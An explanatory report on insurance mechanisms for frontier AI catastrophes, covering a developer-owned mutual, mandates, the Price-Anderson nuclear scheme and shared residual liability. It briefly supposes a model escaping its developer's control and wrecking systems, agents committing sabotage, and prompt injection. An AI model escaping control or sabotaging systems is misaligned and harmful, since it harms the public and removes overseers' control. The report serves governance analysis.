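# Mutual insurance pools and retrospective premiums among AI developers

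## How mutual insurance works, and why AI developers lack cover for catastrophes

In a mutual insurance pool, firms that face similar risks agree to pay for one another's losses. Shipowners and nuclear power companies have long used such pools. Lawyers and insurance researchers have recently proposed them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The proposals concern catastrophes, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and wrecks computer systems, or one that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. In some versions the developers would jointly own an insurer, and in others each would owe a charge after any one of them caused a disaster.

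### Premiums, limits and moral hazard

A firm that buys insurance pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer agrees to pay certain losses up to a policy limit. Liability insurance, the kind that matters here, pays damages the firm owes to others. Policies often have two limits. An aggregate limit caps everything the insurer will pay during the policy period, and a lower per-claim limit caps what it will pay for any single error. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the example of a technology company with a per-claim limit of $5 million. If a data breach harms 100,000 customers and they bring 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes at most $5 million in total, because all the suits arise from one breach. A catastrophe at an AI developer could likewise count as a single claim, even if thousands of people sued.

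Insurers can make these promises because losses at different firms mostly strike independently. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance in any year of a $1 million loss. The insurer should expect about ten claims a year, and if every firm pays $16,000, the total of $16 million will cover the claims in roughly 97 years out of 100. If the losses instead come from a single event that hits all 1,000 firms together, the average yearly cost is the same, but once a century the insurer owes $1 billion and has $16 million plus whatever capital it holds. Insurers can pass on part of their risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but reinsurers also need losses that rarely happen together. They can absorb a hurricane in Florida because an earthquake in Japan rarely comes in the same week.

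Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, and a higher limit makes it worse. Insurers counter it by leaving the first part of each loss with the customer (the deductible), charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, requiring them to meet safety standards, and refusing claims that arise from gross negligence. Whether these measures outweigh the moral hazard has long been disputed. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes firms safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) is a reply to them. Trout thinks insurers can do so, above all for catastrophes, where firms' own incentives are weakest, but only if governments steer the market. Trout has an interest in the question as a research fellow at the Artificial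 Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, but did the research before taking the job.

### Four kinds of insurer

Outside investors own a stock insurer. They put up its capital, take its profits and lose their money when claims run too high. A mutual belongs to the firms it covers, so they share its surpluses and losses.

A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft both use captives for some of their risks. A joint underwriting association is a pool that insurance companies form, with regulators' approval, to cover a risk the ordinary market refuses. The US nuclear industry relies on both a joint underwriting association, American Nuclear Insurers, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

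### Paying before a loss and paying after it

Who owns an insurer determines who covers the shortfall when claims exceed its funds. Suppose five developers form a mutual and each pays a $200 million premium in advance, creating a fund of $1 billion. If one member's model then causes $4 billion of damage, all of it within the terms of the cover, the fund is $3 billion short.

If the members owe nothing beyond their premiums, the victims go without that $3 billion unless the member at fault can pay it. Many mutuals therefore reserve the right to make a call, which is a demand for further payment from members when premiums fall short of claims. With equal shares, each of the five would owe another $600 million. The size of a call depends on the shortfall, so nobody knows it until the claims come in.

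A retrospective premium is a charge set by a rule in advance but due only after a loss. The five developers might agree, or a statute might require them, to pay up to $500 million each after any loss the fund cannot cover. That would raise $2.5 billion and leave $500 million unpaid.

| Arrangement | Each member pays before the loss | Each member pays after it | Damages the pool leaves unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
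| Advance premium only | $200 million | nothing | $3 billion |
| Advance premium and an unlimited call | $200 million | $600 million | none |
| Advance premium and a retrospective premium of up to $500 million | $200 million | $500 million | $500 million |

In practice, calls and retrospective premiums can work similarly, since a mutual's rules may cap its calls. Both are less secure than premiums paid in advance, because the money is not yet in the fund and members may be unable to pay when it is due. If the damage bankrupts the member that caused it, the other four must pay $750 million each to meet the call. Under the retrospective rule, their payments remain capped at $500 million each, and the unpaid damages rise to $1 billion. Paying afterwards lets members keep their money in years without a catastrophe, which should be nearly all of them if catastrophes are rare.

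If a stock insurer replaced the mutual, the five would owe nothing beyond their premiums. The insurer's shareholders would bear the $3 billion, up to the limit of its capital and reinsurance.

### When the damages exceed the firm

A firm needs liability insurance only for harm that a court would make it pay for. Under negligence, an injured person must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the firm pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. When victims have to prove fault, an insurer can gain more by paying for a good lawyer than by making the product safer. Trout describes cyber insurers supplying lawyers who, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company.

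Under either rule, a firm cannot pay more than it has. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. If a developer worth $40 billion had a model that caused $100 billion in damage, the victims would recover only 40% of their losses even if they received the firm's entire value.

The cap on the firm's losses affects its decisions before anyone is hurt. Say the chance of this disaster is 1% a year. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is 1% of $40 billion, or $400 million. A safety programme that removed the danger for $600 million a year would be worth it for society but would leave the firm $200 million a year worse off. The firm also gains nothing by shrinking the disaster from $100 billion to $50 billion, since it would lose its full $40 billion either way.

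Insurance can repair this in principle. An insurer that had to pay the whole $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion a year, but would cut the premium to almost nothing if it could see that the safety programme was in place. The firm would then gain by spending $600 million on the programme to save $1 billion in premiums. But no such firm would buy the policy voluntarily, because it would be paying $1 billion a year to remove an expected loss of $400 million. That is why Trout says the remedy needs a legal mandate. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that find this problem in practice, and Judson Boomhower's research on drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. T. Randolph Beard pointed out that precautions cost a nearly insolvent firm little, because the money it spends on them would otherwise have gone to its victims. But this matters less the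 rarer the accident, so it offers little reassurance about catastrophes.

How far real developers fit the picture is uncertain and changes quickly. In the 2025 article, Trout asked which of them a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay. Many of the start-ups plausibly could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it would depend on whether investors put in more money. Trout used a value of about $60 billion for Anthropic, but investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). A $20 billion liability looks manageable at that valuation, but a valuation is not cash, and a disaster large enough to cause such damages would probably also reduce the valuation substantially.

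### The shortage of cover in late 2026

Most insurance policies now in force neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. They never priced the risk, but a court may well hold that the policy's general wording includes it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026.

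Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, gathers the evidence in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and US state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which any insurer can attach to a general liability policy, took effect on January 1, 2026. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could void the cover. These filings slightly overstate the retreat, because insurers may not use the exclusions they are allowed. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use the one it filed. The filings also mainly concern businesses that use AI, which have separate policies from the companies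 that build it.

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is well above the maximum of $25 million to $50 million per customer under the new specialist AI policies, but small compared with the lawsuits frontier developers face. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, and its insurance did not fully cover the settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity, the capital insurers are willing to commit to one kind of risk, for model providers. As for catastrophes, Trout considers it all but certain that developers' existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical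 infrastructure.

Insurers may have the money to offer AI developers much more cover. They have written single policies in the low billions for airlines and nuclear operators, and Trout estimates that no company has assembled more than $20 billion of cover by combining policies. US property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, but that surplus already backs many other policies. Trout estimates that their limits total $30 trillion to $45 trillion, assuming that customers pay an average premium of 2% to 3% of the limit. At that rate, $1 billion of cover would cost $20 million to $30 million a year. A developer should expect to pay more for catastrophe cover, because insurers have to hold extra capital against rare and enormous losses, and capital costs money. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear catastrophes in the low tens of billions, under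 strain, and that anything much larger would need governments. That estimate is roughly two orders of magnitude above OpenAI's $300 million, and the gap has more to do with insurers' reluctance to offer cover than with a lack of money.

Insurers are reluctant partly because losses could be correlated. The three largest model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could harm thousands of businesses at once, and an insurer that covered the developer might also have covered many of its customers. Insurers also cannot easily see how a developer tests its systems. CSIS reports that generative AI fails outright on three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable, including the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information. Trout thinks the complaint about missing data is overdone. Nuclear insurers once had almost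 no data, yet by the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000. The nuclear case shows that insurers can price a new danger from little evidence. It is less reassuring for AI, which changes every few months, unlike reactors, and Trout concedes that this is the real difficulty.

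Anthropic has since described the problem to investors in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In the risk section of the prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Lawyers draft such passages to protect the company from shareholder suits and tend to list every danger they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is stronger evidence about insurance, because Anthropic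 knows what insurers have offered it and the warning agrees with what brokers say.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked at setting up captives. A captive makes a company put money aside and can buy some reinsurance, but it doesn't bring in other firms to share the loss. CSIS calls it "a balance sheet partition". Smaller developers may not be able to afford a captive. A captive also does little to restrain its parent, because the people who would have to demand safer conduct work for the parent.

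## A mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers

Trout proposes that the developers insure one another through a nonprofit mutual, rather than each bearing its own losses through a captive. Each developer's premium would rise with the riskiness of its models and the scale of its business. The members would elect the mutual's board, and no single developer could control it. Trout thinks this would make the insurer independent enough to impose terms that a member dislikes.

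In the 2025 article, Trout presented the mutual as the likely product of a carefully drafted law requiring developers to insure. By July 2026, Trout and colleagues listed it as one of four ways to cover AI catastrophes, alongside government backstops, special liability rules, and bonds whose buyers lose their money if a disaster strikes. They describe it as a group captive, an insurer that several policyholders own together. They expect it to use the expertise of ordinary insurers and reinsurers but get most of its money elsewhere. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) give the mutual three jobs: enforcing standards, having peers review incidents, and pooling safety research.

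All three have a commercial interest in AI insurance because they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Rune Kvist, a former product lead at Anthropic, is its chief executive and founded it with Rajiv Dattani. The company develops technical standards, audits and risk models for insurers, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. A mutual would need all of these, and AIUC would be an obvious supplier. However, their position does not always follow their employer's interest. AIUC works in the market for small and medium accidents, where Trout argues that governments have little reason to intervene because insurers have begun to offer cover without a mandate. Kvist also believes governments should play a key role in regulating catastrophic risks, according to the Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025).

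### What the mutual would do

Economists usually justify compulsory insurance by arguing that a firm takes too little care when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout started from that argument but came to think it secondary for the frontier developers, since the richest of them could pay any loss that private insurers could cover. Trout guesses that Sam Altman at OpenAI and Elon Musk at xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. Trout thinks carelessness comes more from competition among the developers and the psychology of the people who run them.

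This conclusion is awkward for a proposal that would make each developer carry about $2 billion of insurance. If $80 billion in cash would not change Altman's behaviour, the size of a $2 billion policy will not change it either. The mutual would have to work mainly through the conditions it set and what it learned from inspecting its members.

A mutual could set conditions of cover to keep members from neglecting safety in the race for market share. Some safety work wins customers, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts. Work on rare catastrophes brings in few customers, and a rival that skips it can release its model sooner. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) cites the recent example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing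 ahead". A mutual could require every member to run the same tests before a release, so that no member fell behind the others by running them. Trout gives the more modest example of an AI insurer requiring defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Cyber insurers already set a similar condition by refusing cover to firms that lack multi-factor authentication.

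Even if the mutual could not tell careful members from careless ones, it could base premiums on the scale of deployment. This would make rapid expansion more expensive, though it would not reward precautions.

Pooled research addresses a different problem: safety research benefits firms that did not pay for it. Suppose a method for catching sabotage by AI agents would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $60 million overall, so each would prefer to wait for a rival to do it. If each contributed $20 million through the mutual, each would gain $20 million overall. Trout expects pooling to help research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents and on testing models for dangerous capabilities. But the mutual would have no reason to fund wholly new ways of building AI, because these would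 not make the models it already covers safer. Many experts think safety will eventually require such approaches, so public grants would still have to pay for them.

Inspection would protect the industry's reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole US nuclear industry, and Trout expects a serious AI accident to have the same effect on AI developers. A developer that skimps on safety keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. Members of a mutual would have a financial reason to inspect one another and a contract that gave inspectors access. The inspections could be fairly cheap, because experts can attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a live reactor.

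After an accident, experts from other members would review what had happened. Members would want to know the cause because they would all pay if the same fault led to a second accident elsewhere. Trout, Kvist and Dattani contrast this review with the courts, where lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation.

Negligence law could undermine this. In practice, courts decide whether a firm was careless largely by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore reduce its claims by keeping the industry's standards low. If no developer runs a certain test, a court is unlikely to find one of them negligent for omitting it. Trout concludes that under negligence such an insurer would bring the worst firms up to the usual standard but might resist raising that standard. A review that found the usual safeguards inadequate could cost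 the mutual a great deal in later lawsuits. Under strict liability the mutual would pay whether or not the safeguards were adequate, and could save money only if accidents became rarer or smaller. Trout acknowledges that very large or unpredictable losses might persuade an insurer to raise standards even under negligence. Still, the case for peer review is much stronger if legislators also change the liability rules.

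Inspectors and reviewers would have to understand the models, and nearly everyone who understands them works for a developer. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done in their own industry. But a borrowed engineer would see a rival's secrets and then return to their own employer. The mutual would need rules about what visiting engineers could look at, and strict rules would make problems harder to find.

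Joint ownership might also reduce the risk that a developer releases a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous kind of model is safe to release. If they decide separately and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 23%. With ten developers, it is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful step becomes more likely as more well-meaning actors are able to take it alone. If three of the five developers had to agree before anyone could release the model, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Trout sees the members' votes for the board as the nearest practical thing to letting rivals vote on each other's conduct. The actual improvement would be smaller, because developers who rely on similar tests will often make the same mistake, and because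 voting for a board gives members much less control than voting on each release.

Trout also expects the founders of young, fast-growing companies to underrate rare disasters. The developer that moves fastest is likely to be one that underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overvalued the prize. A specialised insurer would employ people to study catastrophes full-time, but they would answer to a board chosen by the developers, who would prefer low premiums. Trout therefore wants the law to set conditions on the insurer as well as on the developers.

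### A worse mandate and a better one

Trout does not expect the mutual to form by default, and so proposes that the law require developers to carry insurance. To show how much the details would matter, Trout compares a mandate that would achieve little with one that might work.

| | Worse mandate: broad, shallow and permissive | Better mandate: narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that deploy their models | The few developers at the frontier |
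| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including pure captives | No pure captives, and a financial strength rating of A or better |

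Under the worse mandate, insurance would be easy to find because several specialist insurers would compete to sell it. Some would underprice their policies to win customers and gather data on losses. They would have little reason to study the technology first, because they could absorb a $100 million loss and learn from it. They would also have many policies to oversee, and inspecting each customer closely would cost too much. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and otherwise treat them as one item in a long list of risks. An industry insider told Trout that insurers might at best set up a working group on catastrophes, and at worst add them to the duties of somebody who was already busy.

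The better mandate would concentrate the money on a few companies and a few kinds of disaster. An insurer that could lose $2 billion on one policy cannot wait for accidents before deciding what to charge. It would have to work out in advance how a disaster might happen, and it would have only a handful of customers to examine. Trout's case studies also suggest that insurers can suffer badly from dangers they never considered, such as the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the mandate could require the insurer to search systematically for new threats.

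The required rating would come from an agency such as AM Best, which judges whether insurers can pay their claims. The requirement is meant to stop the developers from pressing their own insurer to charge too little, since an insurer that undercharged would risk losing its rating and with it the right to sell the cover. A new mutual would also have to raise substantial capital before it could earn an A rating.

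The mutual has no money at stake above its $2 billion limit, so a $3 billion disaster would cost it as much as a $100 billion one. Trout discusses a similar problem with legal caps on liability and thinks that a high enough cap would do little harm, because firms and insurers would probably take much the same precautions once the possible damage passed a certain size. If that is wrong, the mandate would do least to prevent the largest disasters, which are the main reason for having it.

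### Why the ban on pure captives matters

Without the ban, the largest developers would meet the mandate through their own insurance subsidiaries, known as captives. Captives save their owners an outside insurer's profit margin and involve less paperwork and disclosure. AI companies and their suppliers already have reasons to use them. Naik (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* that self-insurance is changing the market for cover against physical damage to data centres.

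A captive would formally satisfy the mandate but barely change the developer's incentives, since its managers answer to the developer. An insurer that sells to the public tries to avoid a lower rating because it may lose customers, but a captive's only customer may gladly accept the lower rating in exchange for more freedom. A captive also has no stake in the industry's reputation and no reason to pay for research that would help its parent's rivals.

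Each departure would weaken the mutual for the developers that stayed. In the earlier example, a $100 million research project was worth $40 million to each of five developers. If two of them left for captives, the project would still be worth $120 million to the other three. If a third left, it would be worth only $80 million to the last two, and they would drop it. The richest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, are the best able to leave. If they did, smaller developers would have to buy insurance on an open market that barely exists, at prices that could drive them out of business. Trout therefore defends the ban partly as a way to protect competition.

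A developer could comply with a ban on captives and still insure itself through fronting, a common arrangement in which an outside insurer issues a policy and then passes nearly all of the risk to the customer's own captive as reinsurance. To prevent this, the law would also have to limit how much risk the insurer could pass back.

### The threat of a joint underwriting association

The better mandate is designed to require more insurance than the market is likely to sell. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of perhaps 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects insurers to stop offering the cover much above $500 million, and the mandate would require four times that amount.

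With captives banned and ordinary insurers unwilling, the developers could comply by forming a mutual, or regulators could make insurance companies cover them through a joint underwriting association. Trout wants governments to encourage a mutual and threaten to impose the association. The association would charge more, because insurers would expect a profit for taking on a risk they had tried to avoid, and it would probably have a more adversarial relationship with the developers. Trout hopes the threat would push competitors who distrust each other to cooperate.

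Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover for $160 million a year, or 8% of the limit. The insurer collects $800 million. In a year without claims, the insurance companies behind a joint underwriting association would keep whatever remained after expenses, while a mutual could hold some of it in reserve and return the rest to its members. But if one developer caused a disaster that used up its full $2 billion of cover, that year's premiums would fall $1.2 billion short. The association's insurers would have to pay the difference, whereas a mutual would have to draw on reserves, reinsurance or its members. The mutual looks cheaper partly because its members bear a risk that they would otherwise pay insurers to bear. A developer that expects a rival to cause the disaster might reasonably prefer the more expensive policy.

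Developers also have to believe the threat. If the mandate took effect with neither insurer in place, enforcing it would mean halting frontier AI development, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory. Developers might delay, expecting the government to back down first. The threat would be more convincing if regulators prepared the association before the mandate took effect. Trout regards the association as a good second choice that would still inspect developers and set conditions, so a government could carry out the threat without regretting it. Insurance companies would probably object to being forced into a business they are now leaving.

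### Could a mutual form without a mandate?

In January 2026 Trout set out the steps in a gentler order. The government would first give the mutual its "blessing" by signaling that it would not attack the developers for cooperating. A mandate and a joint underwriting association would follow only if that failed.

A blessing might be enough, because large policies are hard to buy and the developers already have an organisation to build on. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they coordinate some of their work on risk. Trout thinks it could become a system in which developers police one another, though it has a very long way to go. Rival firms in other industries have also formed mutuals. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites those of the largest US law firms and suggests that AI developers might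 form one too if the law made them all liable for damages that one of them could not pay.

Trout doubts that such a liability rule would be enough. US nuclear operators have been under a similar obligation since 1975, yet they set up a mutual and an effective system of self-regulation only after Three Mile Island. That is only one industry, but it fits Trout's reasons for doubting that developers will act unprompted. Founders who underrate disasters will buy too little insurance against them. Competitors find it hard to trust one another and fear antitrust suits. The richest developers can cover themselves. A developer that stayed out could also benefit from the members' research and from the public trust their inspections earned, while saving the premium and ignoring the conditions. A voluntary mutual would therefore be open to the same free-riding it is supposed to prevent. It might attract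 mainly the developers least able to manage alone, which would leave it with less money and fewer members to share a loss.

A voluntary mutual would also have little power over its members. It could raise a developer's premium or withdraw its cover, but a developer rich enough to insure itself could leave. Thomas proposes that Congress require the developers to join a self-regulatory organisation, which would write binding rules for the industry under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for US stockbrokers. Such an organisation could fine a developer or suspend its model. Trout's mandate would give the mutual almost as much power, because a developer that lost its cover and could not use a captive would break the law if it kept operating. But the developer's competitors would choose the mutual's board, and the mandate Trout outlines has no equivalent of the agency that reviews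 FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. A government that made the cover compulsory would probably need to add one.

No frontier developer appears to have joined or publicly endorsed such a mutual by early December 2026. The July 2026 report that recommends considering one has 37 authors, including Matthew Botvinick of Anthropic and Adrien Ecoffet of OpenAI, which suggests that people inside both companies know of the idea. Their authorship is not evidence that either company supports it, since the report states that its authors do not necessarily agree with all of its claims and that their employers have not endorsed it.

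## Charging every developer after one fails

A government could also make developers pay for one another's disasters through retrospective premiums, without having them form an insurer. A US law has required this of nuclear operators since 1975, and several proposals for AI borrow from it.

### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. At the time, insurers would sell only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, and power companies and their suppliers said they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. The original Act capped liability for one accident at $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million.

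The government no longer makes that promise for large reactors. Every nuclear site must now carry private insurance, which would pay the first $500 million. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3% of the limit, far below the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested to Trout for AI catastrophes.

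If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors in the country pay an equal share of the excess for each reactor through retrospective premiums. An owner can owe at most $158,026,000 per reactor for one accident, and no more than $24,714,000 of that in a single year. These amounts appear in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, under *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, as of August 2026. The NRC (2023) set them when it adjusted the previous maximum of about $131 million for inflation, as it must at least every five years.

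The pool has 95 reactors, including one at San Onofre in California that no longer operates, so this second layer is worth about $15 billion. If that is too little, owners must pay a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. With the surcharge and the site's own insurance, the total is about $16.3 billion. Some published totals are lower because they leave out the surcharge or use figures from before 2023.

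The industry owes nothing beyond that amount, and victims would depend on Congress for any further compensation. In 1975 Congress promised to review any accident whose damages exceeded the limit and to do whatever it thought necessary to protect the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

If an accident caused $10.5 billion of damage to the public, insurance would pay $500 million and reactor operators would split the remaining $10 billion. They would owe about $105 million per reactor, spread over five years because of the yearly limit. The operator that caused the accident would owe the same amount per reactor as the others, however careless it had been. It would probably also lose its reactor and face a large cleanup, for which it must carry separate insurance.

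The yearly limit protects owners from a sudden large bill but can delay payment to victims. The owners of all 95 reactors would together pay at most about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

Each year an owner must show the NRC that it could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or accounts that show enough cash. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim over its property. An owner that can afford to repay the NRC but refuses can lose its operating licence.

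In 1975, Congress added a retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor to replace the government's money. Each new large reactor added $5 million to what the industry could pay. When the eightieth received its licence in November 1982, the $400 million from retrospective premiums and the $160 million of insurance then available reached the old limit of $560 million, and the government's obligation for large reactors ended. Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million in 1988.

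No reactor owner has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. The most expensive accident under the Price-Anderson Act was Three Mile Island in 1979, where insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, of the $140 million available. Owners have long had to prove that they could pay, but the scheme's ability to collect from them is untested.

The Act also channels liability to the operator, whose cover extends to the companies that designed, built or supplied the plant. Victims can bring one claim against the operator instead of working out which contractor was responsible. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences. According to the NRC's 2021 report to Congress, victims then have to prove their injury, the amount of their loss and its link to the radiation, but not that anyone was at fault.

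Operators accepted these duties along with a cap on what they could owe, and the cap remains the most disputed part of the Act. Critics call it a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get money that ordinary lawsuits might provide much later or not at all. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, since owners would owe a separate premium for each of the three reactors. The NRC accepts that some very unlikely accidents would cost more than the industry's cover.

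### Friedman's shared residual liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. This arrangement, called shared residual liability, is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations in the United States. States require insurance companies to belong to these associations, which pay policyholders' claims when a member becomes insolvent and charge the surviving insurers for the cost.

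Friedman offers retrospective premiums as a remedy for the race between developers and for their inability to pay for the largest disasters. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and estimates of COVID-19's cost to the United States run as high as $16 trillion. Friedman also points out that regulators move more slowly than the technology and know less about it than the companies do.

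The rule would therefore leave developers to decide how to reduce the danger. They might agree on common safety practices or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. If they formed a mutual to insure themselves against the new charge, it could offer basic cover to members that met minimum safety standards and further cover to those that exceeded them.

Friedman would divide the unpaid damages among developers according to how risky each one is. A formula would estimate each developer's risk from the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models (the values adjusted during training) and its revenue from AI. This approach is inspired by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and charges banks according to several measures of their finances and risk. Each developer would pay a share of the unpaid damages equal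 to its risk score divided by the total score of all the developers that must pay.

Suppose there are five developers, A to E. A's model causes $100 billion of damage, and A pays $40 billion, which is everything it has. The other four must pay the remaining $60 billion. B, C, D and E have risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, respectively.

| Developer | Risk score | Share of the $60 billion | Share if B had halved its score beforehand |
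|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | $24 billion | $15 billion |
| C | 30 | $18 billion | $22.5 billion |
| D | 20 | $12 billion | $15 billion |
| E | 10 | $6 billion | $7.5 billion |

By halving its score, B saves $9 billion, and the other three together pay $9 billion more. If all four halved their scores, each would owe the same as before, because the formula divides a fixed bill. It therefore rewards a developer for being safer than its rivals. If the whole industry becomes safer, it benefits because a bill is less likely.

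The charge would also give the other developers a reason to care about A's precautions. In the earlier example, A, a judgment-proof firm, would not spend $600 million a year on a safety programme to remove a 1% yearly chance of disaster, because it would save only $400 million. Under shared residual liability, the other four would together save another $600 million. If they paid half the cost of the programme, A would be $100 million a year better off and the others $300 million. To make this deal, the other four would have to find out that A needed the programme, agree with A on how to split the cost, and check that A carried it out.

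### When the other developers would start to pay

Sharing the cost could create moral hazard. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to charge the other developers only after the responsible one has paid all it can. Guaranty associations work this way, paying claims only when an insurer is insolvent. Since A loses its full $40 billion with or without the scheme, it has no new reason to take risks.

It also has little new reason to avoid them. It would change its behaviour only if the other developers pressured it, or if it wanted a lower risk score in case one of them failed. With this trigger, the scheme would help victims, but most of its effect on safety would depend on what the other developers did.

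Friedman doubts that the responsible developer should always have to go bankrupt before the others are charged. It might be close to an important advance in safety, which its collapse would interrupt. Its researchers and models might also end up with a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. The law could instead charge the others once damages passed a fixed sum, or once the responsible developer had paid a set percentage of what it could afford. It could also let a government agency decide, or keep the insolvency rule and allow exceptions.

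An early trigger would bring back the moral hazard. If the others began paying once A had paid $20 billion, A's expected loss from a 1% yearly chance of disaster would fall from $400 million a year to $200 million. Exceptions for valuable companies would also give a developer that had just caused a catastrophe a strong reason to claim that it was close to a safety breakthrough, which officials would find hard to check.

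Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans, which the responsible developer would repay over time. Suppose A pays $20 billion at once and the others lend it the remaining $80 billion. If A was worth $40 billion before paying, including the profits investors expected it to make, it could probably repay about $20 billion. The others would lose about $60 billion, the same as if A had gone bankrupt. The loan would restore most of A's reason to be careful while keeping the company running, but it would not reduce the others' losses much unless A became far more profitable than investors had expected. Friedman would also consider barring a developer that triggered the charge from government grants and from safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that follow certain rules.

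Friedman also argues that the moral hazard already exists, because judgment-proof developers take risks at the public's expense. Shared residual liability would move that expense to the other developers, who would have more reason to restrain a rival if they suspected that the arrangement had made it reckless. This argument works well for damages that the responsible developer could never have paid. It is weaker if shared liability is triggered early, because rivals would then pay part of what the developer could have paid itself.

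### How the nuclear scheme differs from Friedman's

| | Price-Anderson retrospective premiums | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | About $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus a 5% surcharge | None in Friedman's outline |
| Trigger | Damages above the site's $500 million of insurance | The responsible developer cannot pay, or damages pass another threshold |
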